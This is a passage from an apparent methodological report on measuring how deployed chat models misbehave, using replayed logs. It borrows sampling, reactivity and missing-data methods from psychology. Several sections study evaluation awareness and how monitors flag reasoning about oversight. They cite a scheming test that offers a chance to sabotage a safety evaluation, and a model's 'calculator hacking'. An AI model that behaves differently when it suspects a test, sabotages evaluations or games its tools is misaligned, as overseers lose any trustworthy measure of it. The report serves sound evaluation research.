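### Oversampling suspicious conversations

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could deliberately sample more of the conversations in which misalignment is likely, then correct for having done so. The correction uses each turn's inclusion probability, the chance that it had of entering the sample. A turn that had a one-in-two chance stands for two turns in the log, and a turn that had a one-in-200 chance stands for 200. If y is 1 for a bad reply and 0 for a good one, and π is the inclusion probability, the estimated rate in a log of N turns is

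r = (1/N) × Σ y/π

where the sum runs over the sampled turns. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose a filter that takes little compute has flagged 10,000 turns as suspicious in a log of a million. The testers can grade 10,000 turns, and they draw 5,000 from the flagged turns and 5,000 from the rest.

| | Flagged turns | Other turns |
|---|---|---|
| In the log | 10,000 | 990,000 |
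| Graded | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Bad replies found | 50 | 1 |
| Inclusion probability | 0.5 | 0.00505 |
| Weight | 2 | 198 |
| Estimated bad replies in the log | 100 | 198 |

The estimated total is 298 bad replies in a million, or about 0.03%. Without weights, the testers would have reported 51 bad replies out of 10,000, or 0.51%, which is too high by a factor of about 17.

The corrected figure is much less certain than a sample with 51 bad replies might suggest, because two thirds of it comes from the single bad reply found among the unflagged turns. The estimate would have been 0.01% if the testers had not drawn that turn, and 0.05% if they had drawn one more like it. Allowing for chance in that one count gives a 95% range of roughly 0.01% to 0.12%.

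Oversampling even made this estimate slightly worse. If the weighted totals are right, a plain random sample of 10,000 turns would have a standard error of about 0.017 percentage points, compared with 0.020 for the split sample. This is because the filter misses most of the bad replies, and half the sample came from the 1% of turns it flagged. The best split for estimating the overall rate would be about 660 flagged turns and 9,340 others, which would lower the standard error only to 0.015 points. Oversampling would be far more worthwhile with a filter that caught nearly all the bad replies.

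The split sample is much better for finding examples, producing 51 bad replies where the plain sample would have produced about three. Testers who want to understand a failure, or to check that a grader recognises it, should heavily oversample conversations that look suspicious. But to estimate how often it happens, they have to spend much of their effort on conversations that look innocent.

Correcting for oversampling requires knowing each prompt's inclusion probability, the chance it had of entering the set, because the weights are calculated from it. OpenAI's challenging prompts are an extreme case of oversampling. GPT-5.4's replies to the harassment prompts were unsafe 21% of the time, compared with 0.06% of its replies in ordinary use. Prompts that never caused an earlier model to fail had no chance of entering the set, so weighting can't account for them, even though a new model may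 fail on them.

In replay, the filter can only use the old conversation, because the new model hasn't replied yet. If the filter predicts the new model's mistakes poorly, the weights still remove the bias, but the sample will contain few of those mistakes. A filter trained on GPT-5's failures, for example, would have been unlikely to flag the conversations in which GPT-5.1 began calculator hacking.

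### Which weeks to draw from

Rates of misbehaviour also depend on when people had the conversations. Williams and colleagues drew on these periods:

| Model | Conversations from | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

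The forecasts for GPT-5.4 thus relied on conversations from a period that included Christmas and New Year, and the researchers checked them against two weeks in March. Many students and office workers presumably ask for different things over the holidays than they do in March. The newest of the earlier conversations was also about six weeks old when those two weeks began.

A long window averages out holidays and exam seasons, but a short, recent one is closer to the conversations the new model will have. Williams and colleagues found that week-to-week variation under a single model was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. However, the largest changes between models were bigger than the largest changes between weeks. A large change after a release is therefore probably due to the model, while a small one could easily be week-to-week variation.

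This variation makes the usual margins of error too narrow. For a misbehaviour that occurs 60 times per 100,000 replies, a random sample of 700,000 replies gives a margin of about ±6 per 100,000. That margin accounts for chance within the two weeks sampled, but not for the difference between those two weeks and the next. Sampling more replies from the same two weeks would shrink the margin but not that difference. A tester who has the data should calculate the rate separately for each of several recent weeks and report the spread.

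Testers must also decide how soon after a release to start measuring, because people may experiment at first. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 for two weeks, starting a week after its release. Skipping the first days makes the measured rate more typical of later use, but it misses the period when the developer knows least about the model and a warning would be most useful.

Recent conversations aren't always the best match for future ones. New features can change how people use the AI from one week to the next, and a change in privacy settings can alter whose chats are available for testing.

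## How being observed changes people and models

Reactivity is a change in people caused by measuring them. A student who turns down a swim to avoid missing a beep from the study is reacting to being measured, and so is a chatbot user who rewords a question because a researcher might read it. Something similar happens in a language model when its reply changes because it detects a test.

### Telling reactivity from fatigue and carelessness

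Psychologists differ a little on what to count as reactivity. In *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues count any change that the measurements cause, whether in what participants feel, what they do or how they use the answer scale. Other researchers count a change only if it biases the data.

Under the broad definition, even fatigue is a kind of reactivity, because the questionnaires cause it. But tired participants live and feel as they did before, and only report it less well. Careless participants hardly read the questions, and researchers can catch some of them by asking about the same feeling in oppositely worded questions. Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, excluded 330 questionnaires because the answers to such questions were inconsistent.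 Self-censorship is harder to catch, because participants who withhold something may still give quick, consistent and true answers.

Fatigue is also easy to confuse with habituation, in which people get used to the questions, because both make a person's answers vary less over time. A habituated participant has settled on what a 5 means, while a tired one picks 5 because it is near the middle. Researchers can try to separate the two by checking whether the answers still change with events. If a pleasant lunch predicts a good mood as well in the second week as in the first, the participant is probably still paying attention.

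### What two weeks of beeps did to students

Eisele and colleagues looked for reactivity in the Belgian students described earlier, who answered three, six or nine beeps a day for two weeks. The researchers analysed answers from 151 students and interviewed 50 of them afterwards.

In interviews, 32 of the 50 students said the study had made them more aware of their emotions. But when students rated their current awareness on their phones during the study, the average fell over the two weeks from 3.76 to 3.49 on a seven-point scale. The average did not rise even among the students who later said they had become more aware.

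Eisele and colleagues offer two explanations. The first few beeps may have raised the students' awareness above its normal level, and it then fell back as the beeps became routine. If so, the early days of a study are distorted, and the later days are closer to ordinary life. Alternatively, the students may have based their interview answers on a few striking moments.

Other changes were small or ambiguous. Positive mood fell from 4.74 to 4.63, while negative mood and brooding showed no significant trend. Students took 4.4 seconds per question on the first day and 3.4 on the last, and their answers varied less. More than half of those interviewed said answering had become a habit. The check for fatigue had mixed results, because the link between pleasant events and positive mood weakened, but their link with negative mood did not.

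Forty of the 50 students said they had not changed their behaviour or routine. One had put off swimming, and six had interrupted their sleep at least once to answer a beep.

The study had no group without beeps, and could hardly have had one, because the researchers also used the beeps to measure mood. A slow drift over two weeks could therefore have another cause, such as approaching exams. One way to address this is to vary the number of beeps, since if beeps cause a change, nine a day should cause more of it than three. In the Belgian data, the number of beeps made no consistent difference.

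Ottenstein and colleagues tested the same idea on 313 German students, who answered three or nine prompts a day for a week. They measured emotional clarity, which is how sure people are of what they are feeling, by asking students how easy it was to rate their mood and how certain they were of the rating. Clarity rose over the week, but no faster with nine prompts than with three. Mood showed no trend in either group.

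This is weaker evidence of a change in the students' emotional lives than it seems. To keep the groups comparable, the researchers asked both about clarity only three times a day and used the extra prompts for other questions. The students may simply have got used to the clarity questions. In the Belgian study, which used a single, differently worded question, clarity did not change.

Earlier results are just as mixed. In the research that Ottenstein and colleagues review, most studies found no reactivity for pain, stress or body dissatisfaction, but individual studies found rises in alcohol use and prescription drug misuse. Reactivity seems to depend on what researchers ask about and whom they ask.

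All of these studies rely on self-reports, so people's answers may change even if the people themselves don't. In *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age*, Bilston, Daniels and colleagues (2026) prompted 18- to 24-year-olds three times a day for a week to describe a recent social interaction. Before and after that week, participants also sent in screenshots of the screen time logged by their phones, which didn't depend on their memory. Neither total phone time nor time on social and messaging apps changed significantly.

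The result rules out a large change but not a moderate one. Participants spent about two and a half hours a day on social and messaging apps, and the 95% confidence interval allowed for a change of up to 27 minutes. The comparison included only 74 people. The phones also recorded how long people spent on an app but not what they wrote there.

### Wearing a recorder in public

People don't have to answer questions when their chats are logged, so logging can't make them tired of answering or teach them to use a rating scale. The same is true of the Electronically Activated Recorder, so studies of it are a better guide to the effects of logging. Manson and Robbins (2017), in *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, studied the device under conditions that should have made people unusually self-conscious. California law requires everyone in a private conversation to consent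 to being recorded, so for three days the 72 students in the main analysis wore a large button that read "This conversation may be recorded".

Afterwards the students rated the recorder's effects from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal). They had been moderately aware of it (3.0), but thought it had very little effect on their behaviour (1.4) or way of talking (1.3). These ratings were no higher than in an earlier study by Mehl and Holleran, whose participants wore no button. The recordings partly supported the ratings, since only 1.9% of the students' conversations mentioned the study, compared with about 1.3% in the earlier one.

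That is reassuring about how much people talked about the recorder, but it doesn't show what they avoided saying because of it. Manson and Robbins also couldn't question the people the students talked to. They point out that strangers may have seen the button and kept away, which would have changed a student's day without the student noticing. Six of the 72 students mentioned bad reactions to the button, such as stares and disapproval from friends.

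When students could delete clips, they deleted 1.1% of them on average, and at least half deleted none. But taking the recorder off was an easier way to keep a conversation off the record, and the researchers had told students to pause or remove it if someone was uncomfortable. Judging by the sound, students were not wearing it in 8.1% of the clips. Much of this was surely forgetfulness, but counting only deletions would miss all of it.

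### What people decline to type

Users of a logged chatbot have even more ways to withhold something than people wearing a recorder, who still have to talk to their flatmates for three days. Chatbot users write each message alone, can stop halfway through a sentence, and can easily take a delicate question to another service.

In the two-week sycophancy study, six of the 38 students deleted a total of 14 queries, about 0.4% of all queries sent. Deletions could reveal only a small part of what the students might have withheld, so the low rate doesn't show that they had little to hide.

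Jain and colleagues told students in advance that they would collect the queries for research, that only the research team could access the stored data, and that OpenAI would also process the queries. Students signed in with a Google account. They could delete a query only after sending it, by pointing at a flag under the reply and clicking "Redact From Study". Students who had doubts beforehand could just not send the query, so the deletions would not reflect their doubts. A student with ten questions about a pregnancy scare might ask her usual chatbot nine of them, send the tenth to the study's chatbot, and then delete it. The researchers would see one deletion but not the other nine questions. If she had asked all ten in the study but said they were about a friend, the researchers would see nothing unusual.

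The students do not seem to have withheld everything personal. Their conversations covered every main category of text-based task that people bring to ChatGPT, and the topics included emotional well-being and techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. But some topics may still have been much rarer than they would have been without the researchers.

There is little direct evidence on how an audience changes what people tell chatbots, and most of it concerns audiences other than researchers. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared a chatbot account with others, and interviewed 36. People sharing an account could read each other's chats, and they adjusted their behaviour accordingly. This shows that chatbot users can hold back when they have particular readers in mind. But the effect could be much weaker when the reader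 is an anonymous researcher rather than a flatmate who might bring up the chat in person.

Song and colleagues describe earlier work which found that people often write a post for Facebook or Twitter and then hesitate to publish it when they think about who might see it. In another study they describe, participants changed what they posted on social media after learning that researchers were observing their data.

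Taking part in research can itself make people warier. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a study in which people used a chatbot with a panel that drew attention to private information in their messages. Seven participants said the study had made them more cautious, including one who now removed or faked private details before sending a prompt. The panel was meant to make people think about privacy, so ordinary logging would probably have a smaller effect.

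Other evidence suggests that many users don't hold back. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy in such conversations. A few avoided voice chats because they found it too easy to reveal something by accident. On this account, a chatbot's manner can outweigh a general worry about who might read the conversation.

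These are mostly people's descriptions of their own behaviour, and the Belgian interviews show how much such descriptions can differ from other measurements. In a better test, researchers would remind a random half of a chatbot's users that their chats may be read for research, then compare how often each half raised sensitive topics. Researchers could also compare people's chats from before and after they joined a study, as was done with the phone logs.

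How much withholding matters depends on what the test is for. Suppose people would normally have 10,000 conversations, 500 of them about private troubles, and a model handles 4% of the private conversations and 0.4% of the others badly. That makes 20 + 38 = 58 bad conversations, or 0.58%. If people withhold half of the private ones, the log contains 10 + 38 = 48 bad conversations out of 9,750, or 0.49%. The overall rate falls only slightly, but the log is missing half of the failures with people in trouble. If people withhold their worst troubles first, the remaining private conversations will also make the model look better than it is.

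Replaying ordinary traffic avoids part of the problem, because users wrote their messages before the test existed and without being recruited for a study. But they can still react to the service's normal record-keeping. Someone with a sensitive question can open a temporary chat, and Williams and colleagues left those chats out.

### Three measures of evaluation awareness

If researchers interviewed a model after a test, as they would a student, they would have little reason to trust its answers. Williams and colleagues instead used three measures of evaluation awareness, all on conversations in which GPT-5.2 wrote the replies.

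The first measures whether the model could recognise a test if asked. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the whole conversation and classified it as real use or an evaluation. This method follows *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), whose title states its main result.

For the second, a monitor read the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before replying and checked for statements that someone was testing the model's alignment. The third is broader and covers what the researchers call metagaming, which is any reasoning about the oversight process, such as how someone will check the work.

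| | Classified as a test | States that it is a test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

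Two more sets of ability tests gave similar results on the first measure (98.9% and 99.5%). On all three measures, replayed conversations were far closer to real use than the alignment tests were.

A realistic test should not aim for a rate of zero, because even 5% of real conversations were wrongly classified as tests. Williams and colleagues found that in most of these, people were trying out the chatbot with trick questions or pasting in homework that looked like an exam. Removing such conversations from a replay to reduce suspicion would make it less like real use.

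The replay matched real use closely but not exactly. GPT-5.2 said it was in a test in about 54 of the 299,000 real conversations and about 21 of the 300,000 replayed ones. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap or the similar one in reasoning about oversight. Something about the replay apparently made GPT-5.2 slightly less suspicious than it was in real use. A close match was also easier to get because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversations might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

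The 26.8% figure for scheming tests comes mostly from one of the 15 tests, in which the model has a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. That test accounts for about 6,000 of the 10,000 conversations, and GPT-5.2 stated that it was in a test in 43.7% of them. It did so in only about 2% of conversations across the other 14 tests, and never in eight of those tests. Yet when asked, the separate copy recognised nearly every conversation in those eight tests as an evaluation.

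So if a model doesn't mention being tested, that is poor evidence that it couldn't detect the test. But a detector's flagging a test doesn't show that suspicion affected the reply either, because the detector was asked to look for signs of a test and the model writing the reply may never have checked for them. The detection rate probably overstates how often suspicion affects replies, and the share of replies that mention a test may understate it.

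Williams and colleagues also had monitors estimate how much the reasoning about oversight had influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the cheating tests, but below 0.1 in both real and replayed conversations. These estimates are based on what the model wrote, so they don't show that it would have acted differently without those thoughts. In the experiment mentioned earlier, adding or removing such thoughts had little effect on the answers.

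### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Students know when they are in a study because researchers are ethically required to explain it and ask for their consent. A model usually has to work out from cues in the text that it is being tested, so researchers can make a test harder to recognise by removing those cues.

People also get used to observation. The Belgian students sped up over two weeks, and any heightened awareness they had faded within days. A model without memory of earlier chats can't get used to being tested, so a cue that gives the test away in the first conversation will still do so in the ten-thousandth. Running the test for longer, which might help with people, wouldn't change this.

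Further training can change a model's awareness of being tested, and the effect may go either way. The GPT-5.4 forecasts included a category for reasoning in which the model wrote that it was in an evaluation. In real use, GPT-5.2 did this 10.3 times per 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 did it 2.2 times. When GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from GPT-5.2's users, the rate was 2.7, so the fall seems to come from the model rather than from a change in what people typed. But it is unclear from these rates whether GPT-5.4 suspected tests less often or just wrote about it less. The rates also depend on the grader, since GPT-5.2's rate was about 18 per 100,000 with the monitor used in the awareness study.

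Reactivity is in one respect easier to study in models than in people, because a tester can give a model the same conversation twice, once with a cue that suggests a test and once without, and compare the replies. This directly measures how suspicion affects behaviour, while the three awareness measures only indicate whether suspicion was present or possible.

### Does low awareness make a result trustworthy?

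A test that a model can't distinguish from real use removes one reason to doubt the result, but others remain. In the GPT-5.4 trial, the replay predicted that the model would write about being evaluated at a rate of 2.7 per 100,000, close to the actual 2.2. But the same replay underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, apparently because the software around the model was not realistic.

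Testers can't settle the matter by telling the model that the stakes are real, either. Suppose a model attacks a software project in a cybersecurity test, and its developers suspect that it thought the scenario was an exercise. They could run the scenario again with a note that the project belongs to a real, unrelated person. Fewer attacks would support their explanation. If the model attacked just as often, that would count against the explanation but wouldn't rule it out, because testers can put the same note in a made-up scenario, and the model may not have believed it.

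Leaving out every run in which a model says it suspects a test would help a little, and OpenAI did something similar when it compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor. But GPT-5.2 did not mention suspicion in tests it could easily recognise, which suggests that many runs would remain in which the model suspected a test without saying so.

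## Refusal, missed reports and drop-out

The students in the reactivity studies had all agreed to the beeps and recorders. People who would have hated being observed presumably stayed away, so the studies can't show how such people would have behaved.

Researchers lose information at three points in an experience sampling study. Many of the people they invite never join (the share who do is called uptake). Participants then miss some of the requested reports (the share they complete is called compliance). Finally, some participants leave before the study ends, which is called attrition. Chat records have similar gaps, because some users never let researchers see their chats, some keep particular conversations out of the log, and some switch to another chatbot.

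### Who agrees to take part

Researchers usually recruit through flyers and advertisements, so they don't know how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. Stone, Schneider and colleagues avoided this problem in *A population-based investigation of participation rate and self-selection bias* (2023) by mailing invitations to 3,000 Americans chosen at random from a marketing firm's list. The letter described research on everyday mood and health. It came with a $2 bill, a promise of a $10 gift card for completing a questionnaire, and a card that people could return if they weren't interested. The researchers had guessed that 20% to 25% would show interest.

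| | People | Share of delivered letters |
|---|---|---|
| Received the letter | 2,938 | 100% |
| Never replied | 2,525 | 85.9% |
| Returned the card to decline | 204 | 6.9% |
| Completed the questionnaire | 202 | 6.9% |
| Qualified for one of three studies | 74 | 2.5% |
| Agreed to take part | 61 | 2.1% |

Stone and colleagues randomly assigned the 74 people to one of three offers. All 26 people offered a single 40-minute survey accepted, as did 18 of the 23 offered a week of three short prompts a day and 17 of the 25 offered two weeks of six a day. None of these studies took place, because the researchers only wanted to know who would agree.

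The groups were small, but almost everyone who refused did so before learning what the study involved. Making a study easier can't recruit people who never answer the letter. Logging people's chats requires very little effort from them, but this alone would probably not raise uptake much.

The same team also studied a more willing group. In *Shedding light on participant selection bias in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA) studies* (2023), Stone, Schneider and colleagues invited 3,169 members of a US survey panel, all aged 50 or over, to answer six prompts a day for a week for up to $100. Of those whose decision was known, 29.1% agreed. Excluding people who were ineligible, mostly for lack of a suitable phone, the figure was 39.2%. But only 12.4% of the people invited to join the panel had done so, which puts the estimated uptake in the general population at about 5% (12.4% × 39.2%).

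In both studies, the people who joined differed from those who didn't. White people were more than twice as likely as others to agree to the postal invitation (2.45% versus 0.88%), and women were more likely to agree than men. Among people who completed the questionnaire, those with a strong interest in research on daily feelings were more likely to agree, as were those who took a few surveys a year rather than none or at least eight.

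In the panel, age, sex, income and skill with computers made a significant difference to uptake, but race and personality did not. Predicted uptake was 2% for a man over 75 who earned under $30,000 and had no confidence at a keyboard, and 66% for a woman under 55 who earned over $100,000 and was completely confident. A chat study would probably also lose people who lack confidence at a keyboard, and their short or garbled requests may be the ones a model handles worst.

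Much higher uptake is possible. Drexl (2025), in *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data*, pooled experience sampling studies of children and adolescents and found that 67% of the people approached agreed to take part. Only 88 of the 285 samples contributed to that figure, and researchers can only calculate uptake if they know how many people they approached. They probably often asked people individually in these studies, for instance in a clinic, which is harder to ignore than a letter.

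### Which moments go unreported

People who join a study answer most prompts. According to *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research*, average compliance across the 477 articles in Wrzus and Neubauer's meta-analysis was 79%. Drexl found an average of 72% among young people, falling by 0.8 points with each year of publication. Compliance can be lower when the schedule is demanding. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 Europeans received an average of 11.5 surveys a day for nine days and answered 63% of them.

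Losing a fifth or a quarter of the reports matters little if the missed moments resemble the others. To check this, researchers need to know what people were doing when they didn't answer. In *Eavesdropping on Missing Data*, Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire (2021) had 228 university students wear the EAR for a week while also answering up to four prompts a day. They coded the recordings for 46 features of what the students were doing, then compared the moments around answered and missed prompts. Across 3,678 observations, they found very little sign that missing a report was related to anything psychologists usually study.

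Reiter and Schoedel (2023), in *Never miss a beep*, seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They sent 26,750 prompts to 592 German adults, whose phones also logged their location, movement and app use. Participants answered 78.2% of the prompts. The researchers trained statistical models to predict which prompts participants would answer. Given one answered prompt and one missed prompt, the best model correctly identified which was which 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

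The two results are compatible because most of that success came from the person's record of answering earlier prompts. People who had missed many prompts were likely to miss the next one. When Reiter and Schoedel removed information about past responses, the model's success rate fell to 59%. The remaining success came mostly from information about the person's surroundings and phone use. For example, people answered more often at home and less often on a train.

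Missed prompts bias a result only if missing them is correlated with what is being measured. Suppose one person answers 90% of prompts and another 50%, but both are equally cheerful, and their moods are no different when they miss a prompt. A model could easily predict which of them would miss the next prompt, yet their average mood would be correct. Missed prompts on trains would matter in a study of commuting but perhaps not in a study of friendship. Reiter and Schoedel describe the bias they found as small.

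Both studies probably missed the people whose missed reports are most likely to bias results. Sun and colleagues limit their reassuring conclusion to relatively healthy students. Reiter and Schoedel excluded anyone who answered under 20% of prompts, and their app sent a prompt only when the person was already using the phone.

Evidence from people with health problems is more mixed. *Between- and within-person predictors of missingness in intensive longitudinal data* (2026) followed 306 people in treatment for opioid addiction. They received random prompts during the day and a separate questionnaire every evening, so the researchers could use the daytime answers to study missed evening reports. People who were generally more stressed, more tired or more often craving heroin missed more evening reports, though the links were modest. Participants were also less likely to miss the report when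 their mood was better than usual. But in *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, a study of psychotherapy outpatients, earlier suicidal thoughts did not predict a missed prompt. This is only partly reassuring, because a person's last answer may not show how they felt when they ignored the next prompt.

All these studies had a count of missed reports, which chat logs lack. A psychologist who sends six prompts and receives four answers knows that two are missing. If a user sends four messages to a study's chatbot, researchers can't tell from the log whether the user sent two more to a different one, so they can't calculate compliance.

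### When participants stop

Drexl found that 97% of young participants stayed until the end, although retention was lower in longer studies. But people can stay in a study while answering less and less. Howard and Lamb (2023), in *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, followed 196 students who drank alcohol. Compliance fell gradually from 88.9% to 70%, and fell faster among those who answered less overall. Students with good and poor compliance did not differ in personality, mental health or substance use.

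In the panel study, 193 of the 877 people who agreed to take part (22%) never answered a single prompt. This rate may be unusual, because nearly all of the 193 dropped out in the first two months of recruitment, February and March 2020, when the pandemic was beginning and the study still required a wrist sensor. None of the characteristics that Stone and colleagues measured significantly predicted who would drop out, though several strongly predicted who would agree to take part.

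People with serious mental illness seem to miss more reports and drop out more often. *Compliance and Retention With the Experience Sampling Method* (Vachon, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2019) combined 79 studies with 8,013 participants. According to a summary by the research centre C4TBH, compliance was 11% higher and retention 10% higher among people without a psychiatric diagnosis. A chat study that lost people at a similar rate would end with too few of the users whom a flattering or careless model might harm most.

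A chatbot user can leave without telling anyone, and the log shows only their last message. The user may have finished a project, gone on holiday, or given up after a bad answer. If bad answers drive people away, the conversations of those who remain will make the model look better from week to week, even if it hasn't changed.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing, and the reason determines whether a correction is possible.

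Data are missing completely at random if the loss has nothing to do with the person or the content. Reiter and Schoedel give the example of an app that occasionally crashes regardless of what the participant is doing. The equivalent for chats would be a server fault that deletes one conversation in a hundred at random. Such losses shrink the sample but don't bias the estimate.

The confusingly named "missing at random" means that the loss depends only on things researchers have recorded. Suppose people have 600 chats on phones and 400 on computers, and the model behaves badly in 3% of the phone chats and 1% of the computer chats. That is 22 of the 1,000 chats, or 2.2%. If a fault then deletes half the phone chats, the surviving log has 13 bad chats in 700, or 1.9%. If the log records the device, and the deleted phone chats were like the surviving ones, researchers can recover the 2.2% by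 counting each surviving phone chat twice.

Data are missing not at random when the reason they are missing is tied to the unseen value. In experience sampling, a participant may ignore a prompt because they are arguing with their spouse. A chatbot user may keep a question out of the log because it is about an abortion. Researchers can't correct for this using the remaining chats alone, because the log doesn't show how many such questions are missing.

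Either of the last two kinds could produce the same log. If the phone chats went missing because people deleted the embarrassing ones, the log would still show 300 phone chats and 400 others, but counting the phone chats twice would give the wrong answer. Researchers have to use information from outside the log to decide which explanation is more plausible.

In Jain and colleagues' two-week study, the chatbot failed to answer 97 queries, either because the service was unavailable or because a reply took more than a minute. The timeouts often affected complicated coding or technical tasks, so the histories lack some replies to the hardest questions. Because the unanswered queries still show what kind of task was involved, researchers could partly correct for this by giving more weight to similar queries that received a reply.

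### How large the bias can be

Two numbers determine how far non-participation distorts an average:

bias = (1 − u) × (p − q)

Here u is the share of people who take part, p is the average among participants, and q is the average among everyone else. Suppose that 2.1% of people join a study, as in the postal experiment, and that everyone has the same number of chats. Of the participants' chats, 2% are sensitive, compared with 4% of everyone else's. The bias is

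0.979 × (2 − 4) = −1.96 percentage points

The study would report 2% when the true figure is 3.96%. If 2% of the non-participants' chats were also sensitive, there would be no bias, however few people joined. With the same two-point gap but an uptake of 67%, the estimate would be only 0.66 points too low. When people have different numbers of chats, u should be the participants' share of all chats, not of all people.

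A larger study doesn't help if it recruits in the same way. Posting 300,000 letters instead of 3,000 would produce about 6,100 participants and cut the margin of error to a tenth, but the estimate would still centre on 2%.

Uptake therefore indicates how much a difference between people who join and people who refuse could bias the results, but not whether they differ. The size of that difference depends on the question. Stone and colleagues imagine a study of whether pain makes people withdraw from company. If pain has this effect mainly on introverts, and extroverts are more likely to join, the study will underestimate the effect. The same sample could still show correctly whether people in pain take medication, if extroversion doesn't affect medication use.

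In alignment tests, too, a lack of private conversations distorts an estimate of how often a model flatters users more than an estimate of how often it invents search results. Comparisons between models are somewhat safer, because both models reply to the same conversations and so the same kinds are missing for each. But if the new model is worse only at a kind of conversation that is missing, the comparison won't show it.

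### What OpenAI's replay leaves out

Williams and colleagues didn't have to recruit anyone, but their sample also has gaps. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, users who had opted out of data use, OpenAI employees' chats, and traffic from Codex and from other companies' software.

These exclusions have different consequences. Leaving out Codex and other companies' software mostly limits the scope of the claim. A forecast for ordinary ChatGPT use can still be accurate without covering coding agents.

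The users who opted out resemble the people who never answered the letter, because all their conversations are missing. They may care more about privacy, or their conversations may be more sensitive. Temporary chats are more like missed reports, since the same person may use them only for sensitive questions, so they are the most likely to be missing not at random.

Conversations with attachments are missing because OpenAI's processing system couldn't handle them. The loss is far from random. People attach contracts, spreadsheets and medical results, and these conversations can contain errors that others can't, such as misreading a file or inventing part of its contents. Weighting can't correct this because the sample contains no such conversations to weight. This should still be the easiest of these gaps to close, since it requires engineering rather than a change in what users allow.

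The check after release could not reveal any of these biases, because Williams and colleagues scored their forecasts against real traffic with the same exclusions applied. A forecast could therefore match the measured rate exactly while both differed from the rate across all ChatGPT conversations.

### From 500 volunteers to 38 histories

Jain and colleagues report how many people they lost at each stage of their two-week study:

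| | Students |
|---|---|
| Completed the screening survey | over 500 |
| Invited | 80 |
| Consented | 50 |
| Used the chatbot and did not withdraw | 46 |
| Completed the final survey | 44 |
| Passed its attention checks | 38 |

About 60% of those invited enrolled, but this rate isn't directly comparable with the 2.1%, because everyone invited had already responded to a notice and filled in a survey. They were more like the 202 people who completed the postal questionnaire than the 2,938 who received the letter. Nobody knows how many students saw the notice and ignored it.

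Most of the fall from 500 to 80 came from the researchers' own selection. They wanted students who had used chatbots on at least four days in the past week, for at least 15 minutes a day, mainly in English and not only for coding. They also balanced the invitations by gender and political views, and ended up with 17 liberals, 10 moderates and 11 conservatives. This made the sample better suited to studying political explanations, but the researchers couldn't balance it on characteristics they hadn't asked about, such as willingness to let strangers read their chats. The criteria excluded light users, so the results apply to regular users.

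Of the 50 students who enrolled, 12 were not included in the analysis. Two withdrew, two never used the chatbot, two didn't finish the survey and six failed its attention checks. The researchers needed the survey for the ratings of political explanations, but the test of sycophancy in personal advice needed only the chat histories, so it could probably have used 46 histories instead of 38. People who rush through a survey may also write careless messages to a chatbot, and excluding them may leave that part of ordinary use out of the test.

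The students' compliance is harder to judge. They were supposed to use the study's chatbot instead of their usual one, but they used it on between 5 and 16 days. A student who used it on five days may have needed a chatbot less than usual or may have kept using ChatGPT. The screening survey had asked about normal use, so Jain and colleagues could have looked for students who used the study's chatbot much less than they normally used one.

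### Weights, payments and worst cases

The inverse-probability weighting described earlier can also give more influence to people from groups that rarely join. In the panel study, uptake was 35.8% among people under 55 and 11.6% among those aged 75 or over. The weights are 2.8 and 8.6, so each participant aged 75 or over would count about three times as much as each participant under 55. Stone and colleagues suggest this method, along with inviting extra people from groups that tend to refuse.

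Weighting works only if the older people who joined resemble the older people who refused. It also requires information about everyone invited, and in the postal study the researchers knew only the age, sex and race of people who never replied. They couldn't weight by interest in feelings, though it was one of the strongest predictors of agreeing among those who did reply. Extreme weights would again make the estimate unstable, since someone from the group with 2% predicted uptake would have a weight of 50, compared with 1.5 for someone from the 66% group.

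When participants miss reports, it can help to have auxiliary data, which are records that continue when the main measurement stops, such as the sound clips in Sun and colleagues' study. *Within- and Between-Individual Compliance in Mobile Health* (Cho, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used the number of times people unlocked their phones to help explain gaps in up to a year of smartwatch data and evening questionnaires from young adults. The gaps tended to come in runs, and about 41% of participants had at least one stretch of seven days without usable watch data, so passive recording can be as patchy as self-report.

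Cho and colleagues fitted two linked models together. One described how activity and energy changed from day to day, and the other described the chance that a day's data would be missing, which could depend on how active the person was that day. They concluded that data were more likely to be missing on less active days. They also found that people were more active on the day after they felt energetic, a link that simpler methods did not detect.

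The joint model may have recovered a real effect hidden by the gaps, or its assumptions may have produced it. Simulations showed that the method can improve estimates, but in a simulation researchers know how the data went missing. For chats, a similar model might use records of when someone opened the app, or their own account of how often they used other chatbots. It would still have to assume something about the content of the missing conversations.

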